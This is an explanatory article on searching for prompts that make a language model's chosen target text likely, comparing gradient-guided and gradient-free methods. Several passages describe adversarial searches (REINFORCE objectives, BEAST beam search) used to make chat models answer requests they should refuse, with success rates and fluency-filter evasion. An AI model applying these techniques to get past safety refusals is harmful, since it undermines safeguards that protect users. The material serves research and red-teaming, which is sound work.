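# Searching for Prompts by Likelihood, With and Without Gradients

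## Prompts, probabilities and the search problem

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to whatever might come next. Most people write prompts by hand and change them when the answers disappoint, but a computer can also do this by repeatedly testing a prompt, measuring the result and changing the prompt. Researchers call this automatic prompt optimisation. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) review the field. Most of the methods they cover look for an instruction that makes a model better at a task such as classification or translation.

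One branch of the field has the narrower goal of finding a prompt that makes the model more likely to produce an exact text chosen in advance, called the *target*. Some of these searches only run the model, while others also compute its gradients to work out which changes to the prompt are worth trying. Even for the same target, one resulting prompt may read like a sentence a person would type and another like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

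### Tokens and next-token prediction

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can handle. Older GPT models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and many newer ones have well over 100,000.

Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1. To write a reply, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a tutorial on Google's Gemini models, Dong (2025) gave a model a sentence that grew word by word. The most likely next words were generic after "The", but included "diversity" and "food" after "The best thing about living in Toronto is the".

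A target usually has several tokens, so its probability is a product. The model gives the first target token a probability after the prompt, the second a probability after the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end. Writing x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the target:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product is the target likelihood. Suppose the target is "fresh bread", each word is one token, and a model gives these invented probabilities after two different prompts.

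| Prompt | "fresh" comes next | "bread" follows "fresh" | Target likelihood | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery sells | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Every morning the baker makes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | −1.43 |

The baker prompt wins, and a search that had tried only these two would keep it.

Logarithms are useful here mostly because products of probabilities shrink fast. A target of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a likelihood of about 10⁻¹⁵, and longer targets soon give numbers too small for a computer to store accurately. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For the bakery prompt, −0.69 for "fresh" plus −1.61 for "bread" gives −2.30. As Dong explains, the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and a value closer to 0 means a more likely token. The same holds for the sum, which is the log-likelihood of the target. A difference between log-likelihoods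 corresponds to a ratio of likelihoods, so the gap of about 0.88 between the two prompts means that the target is 2.4 times as likely after the better one.

Optimisation software usually minimises a loss instead of maximising a likelihood, so it flips the sign of the log-likelihood. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. For a reference distribution p and a model's distribution q, it is −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. When the reference is a known target token, p puts all its weight on that token, and cross-entropy reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Ramnath and colleagues note that cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood are the same for a fixed sequence of correct tokens.

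Many programs report the average loss per token instead of the sum. The average is 1.15 for the bakery prompt and 0.71 for the baker prompt. When the target is fixed, the sum and the average give the same ranking of prompts, because every sum is divided by the same number of tokens.

### Forward and backward passes

The searcher joins the prompt and the target into a single sequence and runs the model on it once, which is called a forward pass. This gives a next-token distribution at every position, so the searcher can add up the log probabilities of the target tokens without having the model generate anything. The same pass also gives probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, from which the searcher can compute the prompt's fluency, meaning how probable the prompt is as text.

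A backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the computation to produce the gradient, which gives, for each number involved, how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Developers train a model by using gradients to adjust its weights, the numbers it learned. A prompt search keeps the weights fixed and varies the prompt instead.

A token cannot be adjusted slightly, as a number can. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The backward pass can indicate a direction in which to nudge that vector, but the nudged vector will almost never match any token in the vocabulary. Optimising the vectors directly produces a soft prompt, which works only for someone who can feed vectors straight into the model. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so anyone can type it and at least try to read it.

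Whether a prompt is hard or soft is a separate question from whether the search for it uses gradients. Cui and colleagues describe InstructZero, which adjusts soft prompts without gradients. They also classify Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard gradient-guided token search since 2023, as soft-prompt optimisation because it takes gradients with respect to token vectors. The label is a little misleading, because GCG swaps one real token for another and returns a hard prompt.

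### The size of the search

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token prompts. A machine that scored a million of them every second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to score them all. Ramnath and colleagues define the general problem as finding the prompt with the best average score over a set of test inputs. They note that nobody can solve it exactly for hard prompts, because the number of token sequences grows exponentially with length.

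Shrinking the vocabulary still leaves a very large number of possible prompts. CLAPS, a method described in a survey by Ramnath and colleagues, groups words into clusters and keeps the 2,000 closest to the cluster centres. Filling ten positions from those 2,000 words allows about 10³³ prompts.

A searcher also can't choose the best token for each position separately, because a token's effect depends on the tokens around it. The best fourth token may change when the seventh does. A searcher can instead start from some prompt and improve it a little at a time, but may get stuck at a prompt that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

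A ten-token prompt has about 500,000 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one token, because each of the ten positions has 49,999 alternatives. Scoring them all to choose a single swap takes half a million forward passes, and the next swap takes as many again. Any practical method can therefore test only a small fraction of these prompts, and the quality of the search depends on which ones it tests.

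### Proposing and scoring

Cui and colleagues divide heuristic search, which uses some strategy instead of trying everything, into initialisation, evaluation, selection and update, and termination. Ramnath and colleagues' survey describes much the same loop, which starts with seed prompts, generates candidates, keeps the promising ones, and repeats until it reaches a limit or the scores stop improving. The parts that matter most for comparing search methods are the proposal step, which selects the candidates to try, and the scoring step, which measures them.

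A gradient-free likelihood search scores each candidate prompt by its target likelihood, using only forward passes. The candidates can come from random token swaps, a language model's next-token predictions, or a second model that writes whole prompts. A gradient-guided token search also runs a backward pass, which it uses to shortlist promising token swaps. It then scores the shortlist with forward passes in the same way.

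Prompt searches with and without gradients both use a forward pass to choose which candidate to keep. In a gradient-based search, the gradient gives a first-order estimate of how swapping one token for another would change the loss. This estimate treats the loss as linear, and a token swap is a large enough jump that it can be badly wrong, so the method checks candidates by computing their actual loss. The gradient therefore doesn't replace the likelihood score, although people sometimes describe the contrast as one between searching by likelihood and searching by gradient.

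This affects what we can learn about a model from the prompts a search finds. If two searches use the same target and the same score, but one returns English and the other returns gibberish, the difference must come at least partly from which prompts each search tried. A search that only proposes grammatical sentences will return a grammatical sentence, even if the model would have responded more strongly to something else.

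### What the searcher can see

Which of these methods a person can use depends on access to the model.

| Access | What the searcher can compute | Searches it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Forward and backward passes | Gradient-guided token search, gradient-free likelihood search, soft prompts |
| Token probabilities | Target likelihood, fully or in part | Gradient-free likelihood search |
| Text only | Counts and judgements of the model's replies | Searches that score by task accuracy or by feedback from people or other models |

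Someone who sees only a model's replies could in principle estimate the target's likelihood by sampling many replies and counting how often the target appears. But searches tend to begin with very unlikely targets, and a target with a log-likelihood of −20 appears about once in 500 million replies. Every candidate prompt then scores zero, so the search can't tell which ones are better. For this reason, text-only methods mostly use a different score. The alternatives Ramnath and colleagues list include task accuracy, written criticism from another language model and human preferences. A searcher can also optimise a prompt on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the closed model. If the prompt works there too, researchers say it transfers.

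Providers can offer strong or weak access to token probabilities. With strong access, the provider accepts a prompt and a target and returns the log-probability of every target token. With weak access, it returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, perhaps with a few likely alternatives at each position. A searcher can sometimes score a target with weak access by finding its first token among those returned, adding it to the input, sending another request to find the second, and so on. This takes one request per target token and fails whenever a target token is too unlikely to be listed.

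OpenAI's chat interface offers the weak form at best. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the log-probability setting covers output tokens, so a developer cannot submit a target and get its score. Many recent models do not offer even that. Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they reply, and OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability settings whenever reasoning is on. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* explicitly rules out log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, does not make clear whether those models offer them.

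The setting can be unreliable even where it is available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users who had switched reasoning off got the log-probability of each generated token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but got server errors when they requested two or more alternative tokens. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

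OpenAI's older completions interface came closer to the strong form. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes one option that returns the prompt along with the completion, and another that returns log-probabilities with up to five of the most likely alternatives. If the returned prompt tokens also carried log-probabilities, one request would score a supplied target, but OpenAI does not promise on that page that they do. The page lists only three old models. OpenAI had labelled the interface "legacy" before 2024 and planned no new public models for it. OpenAI has also scheduled two older chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for shutdown on 14 January 2027, after which likelihood measurements on them will be hard to repeat.

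Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. In July 2025 Dong announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with 1 to 20 runners-up for each generated token. By August 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, had reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the two newer models returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply on the same forum confirmed that the 3.x models no longer return them and called this intended behaviour. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but another developer complained in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* about a newer Google interface that seems to lack the relevant settings altogether.

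Companies that host open-weight models disclose more. LangChain, a software library that connects programs to model providers, documents a setting for two such hosts, Together and Fireworks, that returns the top log-probabilities at each generation step. This is again the weak form, but anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it directly, which gives both the strong form and the gradients.

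Gradient-free search does not need access to a model's weights. This advantage now helps little with OpenAI's and Google's newest models, because the search still needs probabilities that these companies mostly withhold. A searcher who can score an arbitrary target is usually running the model on their own machine, where they can also run the backward pass. The case for gradient-free search then has to rest on the prompts it finds and how much computing it takes to find them.

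## What the likelihood score measures

Searches with and without gradients both depend on the searcher choosing a sensible target. The target may be a phrase, a set of correct answers, a preference between two replies, or a sample of the model's output under another prompt.

### Choosing a target

The simplest target is a fixed opening phrase. Someone who wants a model to write haiku might look for a prompt that makes the words "Here is a haiku about rain:" likely. Safety researchers use the same approach to test whether a prompt can get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual target as the start of an agreeable reply, chosen in the hope that the model will continue in the same way. Scoring an opening takes little compute, and the searcher doesn't need to know what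 the rest of the reply should look like. But this kind of target has trivial solutions, since a prompt that asks the model to repeat the phrase will often score very well.

In a task such as labelling film reviews, the targets are the correct labels. The searcher puts the candidate prompt in front of each review and adds up the log-probabilities of the correct labels. The same prompt is used for every review, so it can't score well by spelling out a single answer.

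Open-ended tasks have no single right answer, but people can often say which of two replies they prefer. The searcher can then score a prompt by the log-likelihood of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. *PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a preference loss based on this score alongside ordinary cross-entropy. The score can improve even when the preferred reply becomes less likely. Suppose a new prompt changes the preferred reply's log-likelihood from −40 to −45 and the rejected reply's from −42 to −60. The score rises from 2 to 15, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred reply.

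The targets can also be replies that the model wrote under another prompt. The searcher then looks for a prompt that makes those replies likely, perhaps to replace a long prompt with a shorter one or to recover a lost one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used such targets to find garbled prompts that draw similar replies to readable ones.

### Matching another prompt's output

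Call the original prompt x\* and the candidate x. Each of them gives some probability to every possible reply d. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

KL(x\* ‖ x) = Σ P(d | x\*) × [log P(d | x\*) − log P(d | x)], summed over all replies d

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nobody can sum over every possible reply, but the formula is an average over replies drawn under x\*, so a sample will do. With n sampled replies d₁ to dₙ, the estimate is:

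(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | x\*) − (1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | x)

The first term does not contain x, so it is the same for every candidate and does not affect their ranking. The second term is the negative average log-likelihood of the samples under the candidate, so the candidate that makes the samples most likely has the smallest estimated divergence. As Melamed and colleagues point out, the searcher can drop the first term and so needs only the replies x\* produced, not x\* itself.

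Suppose the original prompt makes a model answer "dog" with probability 0.6 and "cat" with probability 0.4, and that six of ten sampled answers are "dog" and four are "cat". Candidate prompt A gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and candidate prompt B gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1.

| Prompt | Log-likelihood of the ten samples | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −6.73 | 0 |
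| Candidate A | −6.93 | 0.02 |
| Candidate B | −9.84 | 0.31 |

Candidate A wins. If the target had been the single word "dog", candidate B would have won, and would even have beaten the original.

The divergence is asymmetric because the samples all come from x\*. It rises sharply if a candidate makes one of the original's usual replies very unlikely, but only slightly if the candidate adds new replies. If a candidate reproduced the original's behaviour 90% of the time and wrote something unrelated the other 10%, the divergence would be only about 0.1.

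Because the score is estimated from sampled replies, a search that keeps trying prompts on the same replies will end up overfitting to them, so the final prompt needs a test on fresh ones. In one experiment with a soft prompt, Melamed and colleagues found that the recovered prompt came closer to the original as they sampled more replies. A searcher can also get more information from each reply by comparing the two full next-token distributions at every position, instead of looking only at the sampled token. *Prompt Baking* (2024) uses this token-by-token comparison to train a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one.

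Prompts that look similar can have a large divergence. Melamed and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 replies to each prompt and asked it to guess the prompt. For "Name two ways to aerate soil" it guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which most people would call close. The divergence was 19.4, so the original's replies were, on a geometric average, hundreds of millions of times less likely under the guess than under the original. This is probably partly because the original asks for exactly two ways and the guess doesn't. The divergence is also summed over the whole reply, so if the replies were 100 tokens long, it would be about 0.2 per token.

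Melamed and colleagues use KL divergence partly because it limits how much the two prompts can differ in the probability of any outcome. The limit is the square root of half the divergence, so it exceeds 1 when the divergence is above 2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit gives no information about the many prompts they found with divergences above 2. A low divergence also doesn't identify a unique prompt, since *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) found many prompts with almost the same divergence as the best one.

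### The probability of the prompt

Bayes' rule connects the target likelihood, P(y | x), with the prompt's fluency, P(x):

P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y)

P(x | y) is the probability that x was the prompt, given that y was the reply. When the target is fixed, P(y) is the same for every candidate, so by Bayes' rule the ranking depends on log P(y | x) + log P(x). A search that uses only target likelihood drops the log P(x) term, which in effect assumes that every string of tokens is equally plausible as a prompt, whether it is a question or a row of stray brackets.

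*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) blames this omission for the unreadable prompts that likelihood searches tend to return. *GFlowPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets up the search for task instructions in the same way and uses a second language model to supply the probability of each instruction.

To favor fluent prompts, a searcher can add the prompt's log-probability to the score with an adjustable weight λ, which gives log P(y | x) + λ log P(x). Suppose an unreadable prompt has a log target likelihood of −2 and a log-probability of −120, while a readable prompt has a log target likelihood of −5 and a log-probability of −30. The readable prompt scores higher when λ is greater than 1/30.

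| Fluency weight λ | Unreadable prompt | Readable prompt | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −5 | Unreadable |
| 0.01 | −3.2 | −5.3 | Unreadable |
| 1/30 | −6 | −6 | Tie |
| 0.05 | −8 | −6.5 | Readable |
| 1 | −122 | −35 | Readable |

The readable prompt scores higher when −5 − 30λ > −2 − 120λ, which means 90λ > 3, or λ > 1/30. Without the fluency term, the unreadable prompt scores higher because the target is about 20 times as likely after it. If both prompts have ten tokens, the unreadable one has an average log-probability of −12 per token. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, each would have a log-probability of about −10.8, so the unreadable prompt is less probable than any ten-token prompt would be under that assumption.

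For a single target, Bayes' rule gives the prompt's log-probability a weight of 1. For n independent replies from the same prompt, the rule adds up n log-likelihoods but still counts the prompt's log-probability once. If the searcher averages the log-likelihoods instead, as Melamed and colleagues do when they add a fluency term, the matching weight is 1/n. They used 100 replies, and at the matching weight of 0.01 the unreadable prompt in the table still scores best. So ignoring P(x) can't be the whole explanation for unreadable prompts, because with enough samples, a slightly better fit to each one can outweigh a prompt's very low probability.

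Melamed and colleagues gave the fluency term a weight of 0.05 in their main comparison, five times what Bayes' rule would give. (Their printed formula has the term with the opposite sign, which would reward improbable prompts, but their description and results fit the version used here.) The resulting prompts had fewer strange tokens but fitted worse. Without the fluency term, the search got closer to the original prompt's behaviour in about 70% of cases.

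No single weight suits every purpose. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which keeps several candidates at different weights. *ADAPT* (2026) found that heavier weights hindered the search.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested their explanation on 371 trivia questions, using a small Llama model. Each search started from an answer, such as "Roger Federer", and looked for a question that led to it. Plain GCG made the answers more likely than the original human questions did, but its prompts had almost no fluency. Adding log P(x) to the score lowered the answers' likelihood to about the same level as under the human questions, and the prompts were still far less fluent than those questions.

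The same search with the fluency term produced much more fluent prompts when it started from a readable question instead of random tokens, though the answers were then less likely than under the human questions. A model trained to work backwards from answers wrote the readable starting questions. Nando Tezoh and colleagues' own sampling method, which also started from such questions, produced the most fluent prompts. Their result supports including P(x) in the score, but it also shows that a search can fail to reach readable prompts that would score higher.

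A fluent prompt is not necessarily the original question. Given the answer "Roger Federer", the sampler returned a question about a 2018 award for the best men's tennis player, while the original question asked who holds the most Wimbledon singles titles. Many questions have the same answer, and Bayes' rule gives only their relative probabilities.

Fluency is also an imperfect measure of readability. Researchers often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower perplexity means more fluent text. In a handful of examples examined in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text was among those with the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an odd place had the highest. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that base models,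 which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, give ordinary prompts a lower average probability per token than the replies that follow them. If the searcher adds up log-probabilities instead of averaging them, each extra token also lowers the score, so a short, vague prompt can score higher than a longer, clearer one.

### When a better score doesn't bring the behaviour

A fixed opening covers only the first few words of a reply. Suppose one prompt makes the opening "Here is a haiku about rain:" 60% likely, but the model then usually explains what a haiku is, and only 6% of all its replies contain one. A second prompt makes the opening only 2% likely, yet 80% of the replies contain a haiku, mostly without any introduction. The first prompt's likelihood score is still 30 times higher. Geisler and colleagues report a real case from a safety test where the search raised the likelihood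 of the chosen opening to more than 60%, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly.

The exact first word may matter even less. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model begins its answers to school maths problems. Its most likely first token had an average probability of 0.65, roughly 50,000 times that of the twentieth most likely (about 0.000013). When they forced the model to begin with one of these tokens and then continue normally, it got 87.69% of the problems right with the most likely token and 85.41% with the twentieth. A search could therefore make an opening word thousands of times more likely and hardly change how often the answer is right. However, they varied the opening rather than the prompt, and the base version of a Gemma model did become less accurate with less likely openings.

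*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities poorly predicted the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote out in full, even in multiple-choice tests, where the first token can be the answer itself. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were more robust to changes in the question than answers chosen by first-token probability.

Loss and accuracy can also rank prompts differently when the targets are correct answers. In an example with three yes-or-no questions, the model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer more than half the probability.

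| Prompt | Probability of each correct answer | Total log-likelihood | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | −1.53 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.45 | −0.82 | 2 of 3 |

Prompt B has the better likelihood because the model is very confident about two of the questions, but prompt A gets more answers right. Cho and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice by sampling 1,000 prompts across six text-classification tasks. On all six, a prompt's accuracy on the training examples predicted its accuracy on new ones better than its training likelihood did. They replaced the likelihood in their score with a count of correct answers.

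A count is a coarse score, though. With 16 training examples it has only 17 possible values, so many prompts will tie, and changing one word at a time may not change the score. Likelihood still separates those prompts, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues give for using it. Also, Cho and colleagues compared only prompts that came from a language model, so their result is weaker evidence about searches that produce unreadable text.

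Even accuracy can be misleading. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found that the prompts that scored highest on a test of factual knowledge were those that fitted the test's overall mix of answers. A prompt that pushes a model towards famous cities will do well on a test whose answers are mostly famous cities, even if it doesn't help the model recall any particular fact.

### Scoring the replies the model actually gives

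Geisler and colleagues proposed optimising the behaviour itself instead of a fixed opening. A judge, usually another language model, gives each reply y a reward R(y), and the search looks for the prompt with the highest expected reward:

Expected reward = Σ P(y | x) × R(y), summed over all replies y

If the judge gives 1 to any reply that contains a haiku about rain and 0 to everything else, the expected reward is the probability of getting such a haiku, no matter how the reply begins.

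This sum is also too large to compute, so the search samples a few replies and has the judge score them. It then turns the rewards into weights using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. In the basic version, each reply's weight is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If one of four replies is a haiku, it gets a weight of 1 and the other three get −1/3 each. The search multiplies each reply's log-likelihood by its weight and adds up the results, so it favours prompts that make the haiku more likely and the other replies less likely. It samples new replies after each change to the prompt, so the targets change as the model's replies do.

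The fixed opening is a special case, in which the only "sample" is always the chosen phrase and its reward is always 1. The more general version has trouble at the start of a search because, if none of the sampled replies shows the behaviour, they all have the same reward and the basic weights are all zero. Geisler and colleagues therefore include a reply chosen in advance, which can be the old fixed opening, so the new objective still relies on the old one at the start.

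In Geisler and colleagues' safety tests, the new objective raised the success rate on every model they tried, with two different gradient-based searches. Some rates rose only slightly, while others more than doubled. For one of the searches, however, the same judge supplied the rewards and measured success, so some of the gain could have come from replies that the judge mistakenly counted as successes. They checked randomly chosen replies and saw no systematic problem of this kind.

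## Token-by-token search without gradients

A forward pass on one prompt gives the probability of every possible next token, but no single pass shows which prompt token would make a chosen next token most likely. Finding that prompt token without gradients requires trying different tokens in the prompt and running the model on each version.

### Greedy back-generation

The most thorough approach tries every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, introduced a version called greedy back-generation. It builds a prompt in front of a fixed piece of text, starting from the end of the prompt:

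1. Put each token in the vocabulary in front of the fixed text, one after another, and compute the target's probability each time.
2. Keep the token that gives the highest probability.
3. Put each token in the vocabulary in front of the one just kept, and again keep the best.
4. Repeat until the prompt is long enough.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each new prompt token takes 50,000 evaluations, so a ten-token prompt takes 500,000. Adding one prompt token took Bhargava and colleagues 1 to 4 minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and 5 to 20 minutes with a 40-billion-parameter model on two A100s. At the smaller model's rate, a ten-token prompt would take 10 to 40 minutes per target.

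For a one-token prompt the answer is exact, because the search has tried every possibility. Longer prompts come with no such guarantee, because the search never goes back on a choice. Suppose the fixed text is "On Saturday we bought some", the target is "bread", and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Prompt placed in front | Probability of "bread" |
|---|---|
| bakery | 0.20 |
| dough | 0.12 |
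| sour | 0.02 |
| the bakery | 0.25 |
| sour dough | 0.45 |

The search keeps "bakery" in the first round. In the second, it finds that "the" is the best token to put before "bakery", and it stops with a score of 0.25. It never tries "sour dough", because "dough" scored lower than "bakery" in the first round. The best single token may not appear in the best pair, so a search guaranteed to find that pair would have to score all 2.5 billion pairs instead of 100,000 candidates.

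Unless candidates tie, back-generation can return only one prompt of each length, and that prompt always ends with the best single token. The method does not favour fluent text, since it treats a stray bracket the same as a common word. It also needs the target's probability after every candidate, which would take at least half a million requests through a paid interface.

### Random replacement

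A random search tries far fewer tokens. In its simplest form, it picks a position in the prompt, puts a random token there, scores the new prompt and keeps the change if the score improves. Each attempt takes one forward pass. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) used a version of this search as a baseline in tests that changed words in a text until a classifier gave it a different label.

A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck when two tokens have to change together. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes this problem for searches that also reward fluency. To get from "New York" to "Los Angeles" one token at a time, the search must pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles". Either one makes the prompt much less fluent, so the search will usually reject it, even when "Los Angeles" would have scored better than "New York".

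Replacing every token at once avoids this problem but discards what the search has found so far. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used such a method, called RandomToken, which redrew ten tokens uniformly from the vocabulary on every attempt. It stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer, and if that never happened, it returned the last prompt it had tried. The version in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) kept the best of up to 500 attempts, about as many candidates as GCG scored in four rounds in the same study.

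Each draw ignores the earlier ones, so the result is the best of 500 random prompts. The chance that at least one of them is among the best 1% of all ten-token prompts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. For the best 0.1% it is 39%, and for the best one in a million it is only 0.05%. Random replacement therefore works well only when many prompts are good enough.

Uniform redrawing can produce any prompt of the chosen length, except those with special tokens if the searcher leaves these out, but in practice it will never produce a readable one. If English allowed about 20 sensible tokens at each position, about 10¹³ of the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts would be readable. Random drawing would produce one about once in 10³⁴ attempts.

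The original RandomToken requires the least access to the model of any of these methods. The searcher only has to know whether the model's answer was wrong, and can often tell from the reply. Keeping the best of many failed attempts requires a probability or some other graded score.

### Beam search

If the search in the bread example had kept two tokens after the first round instead of one, "dough" would have been one of them, and the search could then have put "sour" in front of it. Beam search keeps several partial prompts at each step in this way. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) combines beam search with the model's own predictions in a method called BEAST.

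BEAST builds the prompt from left to right. At each step, it samples several different tokens from the model's next-token distribution for each partial prompt and appends each token to make a new candidate. It then scores all the candidates by target likelihood and keeps the best few for the next step. It also saves the best prompt found so far, since a shorter prompt may score higher than the final one.

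*ADAPT* tested this kind of search with a beam of 128 partial prompts and 32 extensions of each. That gives 128 × 32 = 4,096 candidates per step and 40,960 over ten steps, about a twelfth of what greedy back-generation needs for a ten-token prompt. Proposing the extensions takes almost no extra compute because, as *ADAPT* points out, the forward pass that scores a candidate also gives the probabilities of the tokens that could follow it.

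Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST on chat models by searching for prompts that would make them answer requests they should refuse. On Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests within one minute each on a single GPU. A gradient-based method that also tried to keep its prompts readable took over an hour to reach 70%. The methods also differed in the candidates they tested, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from skipping the backward pass. On a chat version of Llama 2, BEAST succeeded on only 12% of requests after two minutes, though the other methods tested did worse.

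A larger beam takes longer but succeeds more often. With 40-token prompts on Vicuna, keeping three partial prompts and trying three extensions of each meant scoring about 350 candidates, which took 10 seconds and succeeded 66% of the time. Raising both numbers to 15 meant scoring about 8,800 candidates, which took 2.65 minutes and succeeded 98% of the time. The test was lenient, counting a success if at least one of five replies contained no stock refusal phrase, but people who judged 50 of the replies from the larger setting put the rate at 96%.

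More extensions also make the prompts less readable, because BEAST samples a different token for each one. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9, a search with 15 extensions has to take the other 14 from tokens that share the remaining 0.1. The effect appeared when Sadasivan and colleagues added a filter that blocked any prompt less fluent than the least fluent ordinary request. The one-minute success rate fell from 89% to 70%, so about a fifth of the successful prompts had not been fluent enough to pass. A second minute of searching raised the unfiltered rate to 96% but left the filtered rate at 70%.

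Even so, sampling from the model favours fluent text, unlike exhaustive or random search, because it brings the prompt's own probability, P(x), into the search without adding a fluency term to the score. If whole prompts were sampled from the model and each was kept with probability proportional to its target likelihood, the kept prompts would follow P(x | y), by Bayes' rule. Beam search only approximates this because it keeps the highest scorers at every step, so its prompts tend to have higher target likelihood and read less like ordinary text.

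Beam search builds a prompt from left to right, so it misses prompts whose early tokens score too low before the later ones are added. For example, "sour dough" begins with "sour", which scores only 0.02, and the search will drop it if enough other first tokens score higher. The search also cannot correct an early token afterwards or include a token that it never sampled.

*ADAPT* describes another problem with adding tokens only on the right. It searches for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model, measured at the prompt's last token, rather than prompts that make a target likely. If the feature responds to a single word, the search may keep appending that word when changing the words before it would work better. *ADAPT* therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt.

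BEAST proposes tokens using the model's predictions of how the prompt would continue. A chat interface normally marks the end of the user's message before the model writes anything, so the tokens it returns start a reply rather than continue the prompt. A searcher could take proposals from another model with public weights, but would still need the original model's probabilities to score the target.

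### Swaps sampled from the model

The searcher can also use the model's predictions to change a finished prompt. The searcher picks a position, samples a replacement token from the model's next-token distribution there, scores the changed prompt and keeps it if it scores higher. *ADAPT* calls these changes logit-swaps, after logits, the raw scores that are converted into the model's probabilities.

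Scoring each candidate again takes one forward pass, which also provides the proposals for the next round. A search that tried 32 swaps per round for 100 rounds would need about 3,200 passes. The method needs the same access as BEAST, but it can go back and change any token in the prompt, including the first.

The replacements fit the words on their left but not necessarily those on their right. When a model replaces "bakery" in "The bakery sells fresh bread", it conditions only on "The". It might well propose "man", which works, or "next", which gives "The next sells fresh bread". The scoring pass can reject the broken sentence if the score includes fluency, but the search may keep it if the score includes only target likelihood.

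*ADAPT* describes one remedy, in which the search holds the most important tokens fixed and a second model, which reads in both directions, rewrites the text around them. This also lets several tokens change together. A search that makes only sampled single-token swaps can't do this, so it can get stuck between "New York" and "Los Angeles", just as random replacement does.

Swaps alone also leave the prompt at its original length, so some searches add insertions and deletions. Others restrict which tokens they sample. In one of its experiments, *ADAPT* sampled only from the most probable tokens that together had 95% of the probability. This excludes any token to which the model gives a very low probability at that position, even if swapping it in would have raised the score most.

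*ADAPT* combines several of these methods. It uses beam search to find starting prompts, then improves them with a mix of sampled swaps and swaps chosen by gradient. It keeps separate groups of prompts so that small variations on one early success do not crowd out everything else.

### How many targets a short prompt can reach

Bhargava and colleagues used back-generation to study how much control a short prompt gives over a model's next token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each, and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens to place in front of the passage. They counted a target as reached if the prompt made it the model's most likely next token.

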